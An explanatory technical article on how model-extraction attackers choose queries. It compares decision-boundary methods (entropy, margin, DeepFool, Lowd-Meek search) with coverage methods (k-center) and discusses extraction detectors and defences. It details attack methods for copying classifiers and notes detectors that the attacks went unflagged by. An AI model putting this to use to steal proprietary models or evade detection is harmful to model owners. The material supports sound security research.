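# Choosing queries in model extraction: coverage versus decision-boundary sampling

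## Why does it matter which queries an attacker sends?

Model extraction, also known as model stealing, is an attack that copies a secret machine-learning model. The attacker can send the model inputs and read its outputs, usually through a paid online service, but cannot see its parameters or training data. With enough input-output pairs, the attacker trains a second model that behaves much like the first. The first model is called the victim and the second the substitute, although *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of the field, lists eleven other terms for the substitute. The victim is usually a classifier, a model that assigns each input (a photograph, a sentence, a program file) to one of a fixed set of classes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) counts 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour,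 47 of which attack image classifiers.

An attacker has a query budget, the total number of inputs it is safe and affordable to send, and must choose which inputs to use it on. Services charge for each query or limit how many a customer may send, and an unusual stream of queries can expose the attacker. One detector, PRADA, measures how far each query lies from the customer's earlier queries in the same class, and raises an alarm when those distances stop following the bell curve typical of ordinary traffic. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested PRADA against two attacks. PRADA detected an older attack, which sends artificially altered images, after 210 to 710 queries, depending on the victim model. It never flagged the paper's own attack, which sent up to 30,000 ordinary photographs.

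What counts as a good copy depends partly on why the attacker wants it. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a working classifier without paying to collect data and train one, perhaps to sell as a competing service. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy to help prepare another attack. The standard case is an attack with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. These inputs are much easier to craft on a model whose parameters the attacker has, and many of them also fool the victim model. A close copy also helps with membership inference, which is working out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data.

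The extraction campaigns that made news in 2026 targeted generative language models, which return text, whereas the experiments on choosing queries used classifiers, so their results may not carry over. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) widened the accusation to six companies. China's commerce ministry denied it, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

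### What the victim returns

Some services return only the top class, a hard label. Others return the probability of every class, a soft label. Suppose a three-class victim model gives an image probabilities of 0.51, 0.47 and 0.02. The hard label is "class 1". The soft label also shows that the image is close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the top class changes, and that class 2 is on the other side. Jagielski and colleagues also list intermediate settings, such as returning the top class with its score or the scores of the top few classes, and one that gives more information than a soft label, in which the service returns the raw numbers from which it computes the probabilities.

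Soft labels help an attacker much more than hard labels do. Pal and colleagues attacked classifiers for three image sets with 10,000 queries each and measured agreement, the share of test images on which substitute and victim give the same class. Switching from hard to soft labels raised agreement from 95.80% to 98.61% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and from 72.71% to 86.90% on GTSRB (German traffic signs). On all three sets, 10,000 soft-label queries did about as well as the best hard-label attack did with 30,000. An attacker who gets only hard labels therefore has more reason to choose each query carefully.

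### The extraction loop

Attackers who choose their queries mostly follow one procedure. In Pal and colleagues' version, the attacker starts with a pool, a large collection of unlabelled inputs, and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a random seed set from the pool and send it to the victim. The draw is random because there is no substitute yet to guide it.
2. Train a first substitute on the seed inputs and the victim's answers.
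3. Run the substitute on every input still in the pool. This uses up no queries, since the substitute sits on the attacker's own machine, and it always yields full probabilities, even when the victim returns hard labels.
4. Apply a selection rule to those predictions to choose a batch, the inputs to send next.
5. Send the batch to the victim, add the answers to the training data, and train a new substitute from scratch. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

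The methods differ in the selection rule used in step 4. Some rules select inputs near the boundary, some spread the batch out, and some are designed to do both. A fair comparison between rules is possible only because everything else can stay fixed.

From a budget of 20,000 queries, Pal and colleagues set aside 4,000 for a validation set, used to decide when to stop training, and spent 2,000 on the seed. They split the remaining 14,000 into ten rounds of 1,400. In each round, the attacker picks all 1,400 inputs using the same substitute's predictions, before seeing the victim's answers to any of them. Smaller batches let the attacker use more recent answers but require more retraining. The gain from smaller batches looks modest. When Pal and colleagues went from ten rounds to twenty at a fixed budget of 10,000, agreement rose by 0.94 points on MNIST and by less than a tenth of a point on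 CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which is too little to draw conclusions from.

### Active learning, with a model as the teacher

The selection rules come from active learning, which studies how to train a model with as few labels as possible by choosing which examples to label. In simple cases, this can save many queries. For example, a victim model might label numbers between 0 and 1 as "low" or "high" according to a hidden threshold. Ten evenly spaced queries locate the threshold within an interval of length 1/11. If each query instead goes to the middle of the remaining interval, ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024, which would take 1,023 evenly spaced queries.

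Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) made the link between active learning and extraction explicit in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. They analysed how much active learning reduces the number of queries needed to extract simple models: decision trees and classifiers that split the input space with a single flat cut. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, whose boundaries are curved surfaces in thousands of dimensions, and the evidence for active learning there comes from experiments.

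In ordinary active learning, the labeller is usually a human expert, as Oliynyk and colleagues note in their 2023 survey, whereas in extraction it is the victim model. If a radiologist mislabels a scan, the mistake is noise, and a good learner should end up making fewer mistakes than the radiologist on that sort of scan. If the victim mislabels a scan, the mistake is part of what the attacker is trying to copy. A substitute that labels the scan correctly may be a better classifier, but it matches the victim less closely. The victim also normally gives the same answer to the same input, so there is no point in repeating a query, and it will assign a class to any input, including static that no human could label.

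### Picking queries or making them

That last property lets the attacker either pick queries from a pool of existing inputs or synthesize them. Pool inputs need not resemble the victim's own data. Pal and colleagues used the same pool of everyday photographs, taken from the public ImageNet collection without its annotations, to copy classifiers of digits, objects and traffic signs. They used text from WikiText-2 to copy classifiers of film reviews and news stories. An attacker can synthesize inputs by sampling noise, altering a few real examples, or training a second network to generate them. *Data-Free Model Extraction*, which *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) contrasts with the pool-based approach, trains such a network and needs no real data.

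The source of the queries can greatly affect how closely the substitute matches the victim. When Pal and colleagues sent the CIFAR-10 victim 100,000 images of uniform noise, the substitute agreed with it on 10.62% of test images, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. Ten thousand photographs drawn at random from the pool gave 63.75%. Their explanation is that the victim hardly ever assigns noise to some of its classes, so the substitute never learns to recognise them. Results for text were mixed. On one two-class set of film reviews, random words gave 75.79% agreement, close to the 76.45% from a tenth as many queries of random pool text, but on another they gave only 53.23%. Uniform noise is the crudest form of synthesis, so these figures are weak evidence about attackers who generate inputs with more care.

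A good pool of data to draw queries from may explain more of an attack's success than clever selection of the queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that the extraction results in the literature are mostly due to the data the attacker starts with. As part of its evidence, it notes that extraction papers report copying complex models with one or two thousand queries, while papers on active learning, a nearly identical problem, report smaller savings. This objection most weakens claims about how dangerous extraction is. It matters less for a comparison between two selection rules that draw on the same pool, since both have the same advantage, but it does mean that each rule should be judged against random selection from that pool.

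A better training method can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker CIFAR-10's training images without the labels and compared two ways of training the substitute. Ordinary training on 4,000 queried images reached 86.51% accuracy. MixMatch, which also learns from the images the attacker never queried, reached 87.98% with 250 queries. This sixteenfold saving came from the training method, with no selection rule involved. Giving the attacker the victim's own training images is a generous assumption, and Jagielski and colleagues regard savings from training and from query selection as complementary. Still, when a comparison of selection rules ignores the unqueried images during training, some of the gains it reports may disappear under a better training method.

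### Agreement and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the substitute gives the true class. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share on which it gives the victim's class, whether or not that class is true. In symbols, with victim f, substitute g and test inputs x₁ to x_N whose true classes are y₁ to y_N:

- accuracy = (number of i with g(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N
- agreement = (number of i with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / N

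Suppose the victim model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. One substitute is right on 84 of those 90. On the 10 that the victim gets wrong, it gives the true class for 8 and repeats the victim's mistake on 2. Its accuracy is 92% (84 + 8), which is higher than the victim's, and its agreement with the victim is 86% (84 + 2). A second substitute is right on 87 of the 90 and repeats all 10 mistakes, so its accuracy is 87% and its agreement is 97%. A thief would probably prefer the first substitute, while someone preparing adversarial examples would probably prefer the second.

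A substitute's accuracy limits how often it can agree with the victim, but doesn't determine the exact rate. If the victim is 90% accurate and the substitute is 92% accurate, both must be right on at least 82 images in 100, so they agree on at least 82%. They can agree on at most 98%, because the substitute is right on at least two images in 100 that the victim gets wrong. This range shrinks as both models approach perfect accuracy, and in practice the two scores are often close. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 victim that was 95.75% accurate, and a substitute given ordinary training on 4,000 queries reached 86.51% accuracy and 87.37% agreement. The distinction between accuracy and agreement matters more when the victim makes many mistakes or the test inputs are unusual.

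Agreement also has a limit that better queries cannot raise. Jagielski and colleagues trained substitutes on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with full knowledge of the victim's training set and procedure. Agreement on the test set was still only about 93.4%, because the network starts from random values and sees the data in random order. When both were matched to the victim's, agreement reached 93.7%. Without matching, agreement on uniformly random inputs was 60.2%. The limit depends on the task (Pal and colleagues got above 98% on the easier MNIST), so a score of 93% may be close to the limit on one dataset but not on another.

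Either score means little without the number of queries used to reach it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, recommends plotting agreement against queries throughout the attack, since the final score alone may not show whether a method saved ten queries or millions.

### Two ways to waste a query

Once the substitute is fairly accurate, many inputs in the pool would do little to improve it. If it already assigns an image to "truck" by a wide margin, the victim will usually return "truck" as well, and the attacker learns little from the query. Inputs near the boundary are more useful because their labels are in real doubt. But a pool may hold hundreds of near-identical images that all fall at one spot on the boundary between "truck" and "car". The first few labels provide most of the information available there, and querying the rest leaves the boundary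 between "cat" and "dog" unexamined. Spreading queries out avoids this redundancy, which did not arise in the one-dimensional example because the boundary was a single point. Pal and colleagues note that a rule that maximises diversity may pick individually uninformative inputs, while a rule that picks informative inputs does not remove duplicates. Aiming at the boundary is also difficult because the attacker can compute only the substitute's boundary, which may be far from the victim's early in the attack.

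## How do attackers find inputs near the decision boundary?

An attacker can search for the decision boundary on the substitute or on the victim. Searching the substitute uses no queries, but its boundary may differ from the victim's. Searching the victim means changing an input step by step until the returned class flips. This finds the boundary the attacker wants to copy, but each step uses a query.

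### Entropy and margin

The simplest methods use the probabilities that the substitute gives to each class. If p₁ to p_c are the probabilities of the c classes, and p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the largest and second largest of them, then:

- entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_c log p_c)
- margin = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎

Entropy is zero when the substitute puts all the probability on one class, and reaches its maximum, log c, when all c classes are equally likely. The margin is zero on the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest probability. An attacker queries the inputs with either the highest entropy or the smallest margin, depending on which measure they use. *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Public Data* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) calls the entropy version the uncertainty strategy.

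With two classes, entropy and margin always rank inputs in the same order. With three or more they can disagree, and margin is the more direct measure of closeness to the boundary. Suppose the substitute gives one image the probabilities 0.51, 0.47 and 0.02, and another 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The first has a margin of 0.04 and an entropy of 0.78 (using natural logarithms), and the second has a margin of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.04. An attacker using margin would query the first image, where the top two classes are almost tied. An attacker using entropy would query the second, where one class is clearly ahead and the other two are tied.

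Both scores depend on the network's probabilities, which can be misleading. Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, cite adversarial examples as evidence. A network can be very confident about an image even though a tiny change would alter its answer. Such an image lies very close to the boundary, but it has low entropy and a large margin, so an attacker using either score would not select it. This is a reason to measure the distance to the boundary directly.

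### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed an algorithm that estimates the smallest change to an input that alters a classifier's answer. For a linear classifier with two classes, the answer is exact. The classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b from a list of weights w and a constant b, and its answer depends on whether the score is positive or negative. The boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, and the shortest way to reach it is to move straight along w:

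- distance to the boundary = |f(x)| / ‖w‖
- smallest change = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input is x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and the length of w is 5, so the boundary is 20 / 5 = 4 away. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which moves the input to (0.6, 0.8). The score there is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0, so the new input is on the boundary.

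A neural network has no single w, because its score changes at different rates in different places. DeepFool gets round this by treating the network as linear near the current point:

1. Compute the score at the current point and its gradient, which records how fast the score changes with each number in the input.
2. Put the gradient in the formula in place of w, and take the step it gives.
3. If the network's answer has changed, stop. Otherwise repeat from the new point.

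A one-dimensional example shows why the procedure takes several steps. If the score is x² − 4 and the input is 5, the nearest boundary is at 2. The first step reaches 2.9, the second 2.14 and the third 2.005. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the two-class procedure is a form of Newton's method for solving equations. They lengthen the total change by 2% to push the input over the boundary, because the steps often end on the boundary itself. In the linear example, this moves the end point to (0.552, 0.736), where the score is −0.4 and the class has flipped.

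With more than two classes, each class has its own score, and the input's top class has a boundary with each rival. For linear scores, the distance to the boundary with rival class k is

|f_k(x) − f_top(x)| / ‖w_k − w_top‖

and DeepFool heads for whichever boundary is nearest. That need not be the boundary with the runner-up. Suppose the top class scores 5, class B scores 4 and class C scores 2. If the weights of B and the top class differ by a vector of length 0.5, the boundary with B is 1 / 0.5 = 2 away. If those of C and the top class differ by a vector of length 3, the boundary with C is only 3 / 3 = 1 away. The margin takes account of the gap between the top two classes but ignores how quickly a change to the input would close it. DeepFool uses both.

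DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, so the distance it reports is an upper bound, though it seems to be a fairly tight one. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests, its changes were on average a fifth the size of those from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. They were also slightly smaller than those from an optimisation method that took between 2 and more than 50 seconds per image. DeepFool took between 0.05 and 1.1 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop, for networks that classify small images. At the 0.22 seconds it took for one of the CIFAR-10 networks, scoring a pool of 100,000 images would take about six hours in every round. Modern hardware is much faster, but entropy and margin still take far less computation, since they need only one run of the substitute per image.

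### DFAL

DeepFool active learning (DFAL) uses these distances to decide which inputs to label. In each round, Ducoffe and Precioso draw random candidates from the pool, run DeepFool on each against the current network, and request labels for those that needed the smallest change. They developed it for ordinary active learning, as an alternative to a cruder estimate, the distance from an input to the nearest pool input with a different predicted class.

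In the extraction attack of Pal and colleagues, the attacker uses DFAL to choose queries. The attacker runs DeepFool on the substitute model only to measure how much each pool input must be altered to change the substitute's prediction, then sends the victim the original versions of the inputs that needed the smallest changes. The victim's owner therefore sees only ordinary photographs and none of DeepFool's intermediate steps.

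In their original method, Ducoffe and Precioso also add the altered copy to the training data with the original's label, so each label yields two training examples. This is reasonable when a human supplies the label, since a change too small to notice shouldn't affect it. It is riskier in extraction, where the right label is whatever the victim would return. Some adversarial examples crafted on the substitute also change the victim's output, and for those the copied label would be wrong. Pal and colleagues train the substitute only on inputs that the victim has labelled.

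### Why boundary search can be so efficient

In bisection, the attacker queries the middle of the remaining interval each time, as in the earlier example of a hidden threshold. This takes about log₂(1/ε) queries to reach a precision of ε, whereas even spacing takes about 1/ε. For example, locating the threshold to within a millionth takes about 20 queries by bisection and about a million evenly spaced ones.

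Something similar holds for linear classifiers with many inputs. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* collects the known bounds. Let d be the number of values in each input, ε the share of inputs on which the learned classifier may be wrong, and δ the probability that the method fails to get that close. Then the number of labels needed is:

- with random inputs: O((d/ε) log(1/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ))
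- with actively chosen inputs: Õ(d log(1/ε))

The O leaves out constant factors, and the Õ also leaves out smaller logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the first bound by more than ten, but the second by only about 1.5.

The second bound requires the victim to be linear, with a boundary through the origin, and to answer consistently. The attacker must know that the victim is linear, and the inputs must come from a suitable distribution, such as a log-concave one. Log-concave distributions include the bell curve and uniform distributions over a convex region, but exclude data in well-separated clumps.

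An attacker who can make up inputs doesn't need the assumption about their distribution. In its designers' experiments, one algorithm that makes up inputs recovered linear classifiers with about 2d log(1/ε) queries, where ε now measures the distance between the true and recovered weight vectors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran it against a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 values per input. It got within 0.0001 of the true weights in 900 queries, which would have cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices. It used about 14 queries per input value, close to the roughly 13 that bisection needs to locate a single threshold with the same precision.

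Even in simple problems, active learning sometimes saves no queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the number of labels needed can range from order log(1/ε) to order 1/ε, depending on the classifier being learned. Suppose a victim model takes inputs between 0 and 1 and returns "high" on a single interval of length 0.001 and "low" everywhere else. Bisection can't begin until the attacker has an input from each class, and finding a "high" one takes up to about 1,000 evenly spaced queries, which is nearly all the queries the attack needs.

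Boundary search also depends on reliable answers near the boundary. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues had the digits victim return the wrong class at random 40% of the time, an algorithm designed for noisy answers still recovered the victim, but it needed 36,546 queries. A more targeted defence, which draws a slightly different linear classifier to answer each query, was harder to beat. It hardly affects answers far from the boundary but makes those close to it unreliable. The algorithm's queries were so close to the boundary that the victim returned the wrong class about half the time, which made the queries nearly useless.

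They then recovered the classifier without trying to find the boundary. They sampled inputs uniformly from a sphere, reversed the direction of those labelled negative, and added them all up to estimate the direction of the weights. Getting within about 0.1 of the true weights took up to 10,000 queries, and getting within about 0.001 took around 10 million. The defence increased the number of queries needed but did not prevent extraction, and spreading queries out worked here even though concentrating them at the boundary had failed.

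None of these bounds covers deep networks. The active-learning algorithms behind them rule out possible classifiers after each answer, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider the effect of a single answer on the set of possible deep networks to be too complicated to analyse so far.

### Searching the victim directly

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how to find the boundary of a linear classifier from hard labels alone. They estimated a filter's weights to help find spam that it would let through. The attacker starts with one input from each class and can set each value in an input freely.

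In the DeepFool example, the attacker knew the classifier's weights, (3, 4), and its constant, −5. Here the attacker faces the same classifier without knowing these values, but has one input that the victim labels positive, (3, 4), and one that it labels negative, (0, 0).

1. Change the positive input to match the negative one, a value at a time, until the class flips. The victim labels (0, 4) positive and (0, 0) negative, so the second weight must be positive. Call it 1. This is safe because multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was.
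2. Bisect along the second value to find where the class flips, which is at (0, 1.25).
3. Reduce the second value by 1, to (0, 0.25). On the new scale, the score at this point is −1.
4. From this point, change each remaining value in turn until the class flips, first in growing jumps and then by bisection. Here the class flips when the first value rises by 4/3. That change must have added 1 to the score, so the first weight is 3/4.

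The attacker ends up with weights (0.75, 1) and a threshold of 1.25, which describe the same boundary as (3, 4) and −5. In practice, bisection gives each weight only approximately. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries needed for a given precision is polynomial in the size of the problem, so it doesn't grow exponentially as inputs get larger. The attacker needs more queries when some weights are very small compared with the others, because the corresponding input values have to change a lot before the class flips.

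Bisection needs features that vary continuously. If the inputs record only whether each word appears in an email, there are no intermediate values to test. Lowd and Meek showed that for such inputs, even deciding whether changing a particular feature could ever flip the class is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

Newer algorithms seem to do better even where the Lowd-Meek attack applies. In a test by Chandrasekaran and colleagues on a breast cancer data set, the Lowd-Meek attack used more than 900 queries and produced weights 0.162 from the true ones. A newer algorithm got within 0.0001 using 400 queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Lowd-Meek attack was not designed to minimise that distance.

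### The first direct test

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, made the first direct comparison between boundary queries and evenly spread ones in model extraction. The victims returned hard labels, and the attacker made up the inputs instead of picking them from a pool. They compared three ways of collecting data to train a substitute:

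- Uniform queries: send inputs drawn uniformly at random.
- Line search: search for points close to the victim's boundary, as Lowd and Meek do, and train on all the inputs queried along the way.
- Adaptive retraining: start with uniform queries, train a substitute, query new points along its boundary, retrain, and repeat for several rounds.

With line search, an attacker looks for points near the victim model's decision boundary and must query the victim at each step. Adaptive retraining is described as a search near the substitute model's boundary instead, so the attacker queries the victim only on the points that search selects.

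On linear classifiers with two classes, both boundary methods clearly beat uniform queries. Adaptive retraining was the best of the three at relatively low budgets, passing 99% agreement with 827 queries on average. The Lowd-Meek attack needed about 2,050 queries on average, and 5,650 at most, to work effectively, but it was the most efficient method once the budget was large enough to search along every input value. The two averages are therefore not quite comparable. Adaptive retraining also worked about as well when the service converted categories into columns of zeros and ones before classifying, a setting in which the Lowd-Meek attack fails.

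When the service returned probabilities, Tramèr and colleagues could treat each answer as an equation in the unknown weights and solve for them. The Lowd-Meek attack, which uses only hard labels, needed about 50 times as many queries.

On softmax victim models, which handle several classes by computing a linear score for each, adaptive retraining was again clearly the best, but line search did no better than uniform queries. With 100 queries per model parameter, or 26,000 on average, agreement exceeded 99.9%.

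Neither line search nor adaptive retraining helped much on neural networks at the budgets that Tramèr and colleagues tried. At the largest budget, 100 queries per parameter, extraction used 108,200 queries on average and reached agreement of 99.16% on test data and 98.24% on uniformly random inputs. A better selection method could have added little to agreement that high. The networks were also small, with about 1,100 parameters each, far fewer than image classifiers usually have.

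Adaptive retraining helped on support-vector machines with a radial-basis kernel, which separate two classes with a curved boundary. At the largest budget, 2,050 queries on average, it produced substitutes with over 99% agreement. A curved boundary alone therefore doesn't explain the disappointing results on neural networks.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues later changed how adaptive retraining picks its points for these machines. Their version generates a set of random inputs, queries the one whose score on the substitute is closest to zero, and retrains before choosing the next. They reran the original method for comparison and found large savings:

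| Data set | Queries, original | Accuracy, original | Queries, new version | Accuracy, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 96.98% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

On three of the four data sets, the new version was 2.9 to 4 points less accurate than the original, and would presumably have needed more queries to match it. It is also unclear why the new version used fewer queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that the original method uses line searches that query the victim at each step, but Tramèr and colleagues describe a search along the substitute's boundary, which doesn't match.

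### Why the advantage can disappear

One problem is that a model can have many boundaries. A linear classifier with two classes has a single flat boundary, so every point found on it helps locate the whole boundary. Ten classes have up to 45 boundaries between pairs of classes, and the 43 classes of the German traffic sign data have up to 903. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that line search failed on softmax models because the attacker had to divide the searches among several boundaries. In a neural network, even the boundary between two classes can bend or consist of separate pieces, so a point on one stretch may provide little information about the others. Tramèr and colleagues expected an attacker to need many boundary points for this reason.

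Line search also produces repetitive training data. When the attacker bisects an interval ten times, the last five queries all fall within 1/32 of its original length. They locate one crossing point precisely, but they give the substitute almost the same training input five times. The attacker could have used those five queries on inputs from different parts of the boundary.

Selecting a batch from a pool causes a similar problem because near-identical images get similar scores and end up in the same batch. Ducoffe and Precioso found that entropy and three other methods designed to pick one input at a time sometimes did worse than random selection on image classifiers. They suspected the inputs in each batch were too closely related. DFAL beat random selection throughout their tests, although it also ranks inputs separately.

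Retraining the substitute after every query, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did with support-vector machines, would reduce the repetition, because the substitute should be less uncertain about near-copies of an image once the victim has labelled it. Retraining a deep network this often is slow, and Ducoffe and Precioso argue that it is also unstable, because a single new example may have no consistent effect on training.

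Closeness to the boundary may also be a weak filter in deep networks, since so many images are close to it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that DeepFool found almost all test images very near a boundary in common image classifiers. To move an image across the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had to change it by an average of 2% to 3% of its length as a vector for two CIFAR-10 networks, and by under 0.3% for two networks trained on the larger ImageNet photographs. DFAL can still rank these distances, but a small difference between two of them may be a poor guide to which image would improve the substitute more.

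Finally, the substitute's boundary may be far from the victim's. Suppose the victim switches from "low" to "high" at 0.7, but an early substitute switches at 0.4. If the attacker queries 100 inputs between 0.39 and 0.41, the victim labels them all "low". The attacker learns only that the threshold is above 0.41, and could have learned nearly as much from one query. The next substitute will at least move its threshold up. The error is harder to correct if the seed set contained no input that the victim labels "frog". The substitute then has no examples from which to learn a boundary around frogs, so sampling near its boundaries gives the attacker no particular reason to query one.

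## How do attackers spread queries to cover a classifier's behaviour?

An attacker who samples near the substitute's boundaries may never query an image of a frog if the seed set contained none. Coverage sampling addresses this by choosing inputs unlike those already queried, whether or not the substitute is unsure about them. The main method is k-center, which Sener and Savarese (2017) applied to ordinary active learning with deep networks in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Like Ducoffe and Precioso, they found that uncertainty methods did worse than random selection and blamed repetitive batches.

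### The covering radius and greedy k-center

The covering radius, δ, measures how well a set of queries covers the pool. To compute it, find the distance from each pool input to the nearest queried input, then take the largest of these distances. If Δ(x, z) is the distance between inputs x and z, then:

δ = max over pool inputs x of ( min over queried inputs z of Δ(x, z) )

If the attacker draws a ball of radius δ around every queried input, the balls together contain the whole pool. The k-center problem is to choose k more queries that make δ as small as possible. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, so Pal and colleagues use a greedy method in their extraction attack:

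1. For each unqueried input, record the distance to the nearest queried input.
2. Pick the input with the largest recorded distance.
3. Count that input as queried, and shorten the recorded distance of any input that is closer to it than to the earlier queries.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full, then send the batch to the victim.

Suppose the pool consists of points at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, and the attacker has already queried 0. With two more queries, the method runs as follows:

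| Queried so far | Distance from 1 | From 2 | From 9 | From 10 | Covering radius | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |

No other pair of queries would leave a smaller radius, because two points always remain and no two points are less than 1 apart.

The greedy method doesn't always find the best choice. If the points are at 0, 8, 9 and 10, with 0 already queried and one query left, it picks 10 and leaves a radius of 2. Picking 9 would have left a radius of 1. This is the worst case, since the greedy radius is never more than twice the smallest possible one.

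To see why, suppose that after k greedy picks some input is still a distance r from its nearest query. The method always picks the farthest input, so each pick was at least r from every earlier query. The k picks and the leftover input are therefore k + 1 inputs that are all at least r from each other and from the original queries. For any other choice of k queries, either one of them is the nearest query to two of these inputs, and so is at least r/2 from one of them, or an original query is the nearest to one of these inputs and is at least r from it.

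Sener and Savarese also used an optimisation program to look for a smaller radius than the greedy step had found. To choose 5,000 images from a set of 50,000, with 10,000 already labelled, the greedy step took 2 seconds and the program took 244 seconds. Computing the distances took another 104 seconds. The program improved accuracy slightly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

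### The core-set bound

Sener and Savarese justify k-center with a theorem about core-sets. A core-set is a small part of a data set that trains a model almost as well as the whole set would. The theorem concerns the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong it is on an input. It limits the gap between the average loss over the whole pool and the average loss over the queried inputs. With probability at least 1 − γ:

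| average loss over the pool − average loss over the queried inputs | ≤ δ(λ_l + λ_η L C) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2n)

Here n is the size of the pool and C is the number of classes. The theorem assumes that:

- the pool inputs and their labels are independent draws from a single distribution;
- the loss is never more than L, and for a fixed label it changes by at most λ_l per unit of distance between inputs;
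- the probability that an input belongs to a given class changes by at most λ_η per unit of distance;
- the trained model has zero loss on every queried input.

The proof compares each pool input with its nearest queried input, which is at most δ away. The model has zero loss on the queried input. If the label stays the same, moving to the pool input raises the loss by at most δλ_l. The label may also change, which adds at most δλ_η L C, because each of the C class probabilities shifts by at most δλ_η and the loss is at most L. The square-root term accounts for random variation in the pool's labels and shrinks as the pool grows.

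If every pool input is close to a labelled one, and neither the loss nor the labels change abruptly, the model can't do badly on the pool as a whole. The number of queries doesn't appear in the bound, so an extra label improves it only by reducing the covering radius δ. Sener and Savarese therefore choose queries to minimise δ.

The bound can easily be too loose to be useful. With λ_l = 1, λ_η = 0.5, L = 1, ten classes and a covering radius of 0.1, the first term is 0.1 × (1 + 5) = 0.6. With the 43 classes of the traffic sign data, it is 2.25, even though the loss can never exceed 1. Sener and Savarese use this dependence on the number of classes to explain why k-center was less effective on CIFAR-100 than on data sets with ten classes.

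Reducing the covering radius δ can also take many queries. If the pool fills a d-dimensional space evenly, halving δ takes about 2ᵈ times as many queries, or roughly 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions. Real images don't fill their space evenly, so the actual number should be lower, but k-center has no guarantee comparable to bisection's for simple classifiers.

### Which assumptions fail in extraction

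The most serious problem is that the attacker's pool differs from the victim's data. The theorem limits the average loss over the pool, and applying it to new inputs assumes that they come from the same distribution as the pool. If the victim classifies traffic signs, an attacker who covers a pool of everyday photographs may get a substitute that matches it on those photographs but not on traffic signs, which is usually the aim.

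The two kinds of data can be easy to tell apart. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) built a detector that compares a customer's recent queries with the victim's training data. They tested it on classifiers of clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. At one alarm setting, it flagged attackers who sent ImageNet photographs to any of the three classifiers, but not customers who sent the kind of images the classifier was meant for. The detector was designed to separate the victim's data from outliers, so the distances it measures may exaggerate the difference.

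The assumption about class probabilities also fails when the victim returns hard labels. Each class then has a probability of 0 or 1, and two inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary have different labels however close they are. No finite λ_η therefore works for a pool with inputs right up to the boundary, so the bound is least reliable in the region that boundary sampling targets. A soft-label victim's probabilities usually change continuously, though perhaps very fast.

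Zero loss on the queried inputs is also unlikely. Pal and colleagues train their substitutes with regularisation and early stopping, which will usually leave some loss on the training data. Sener and Savarese accept that assuming zero loss isn't fully realistic even in ordinary active learning.

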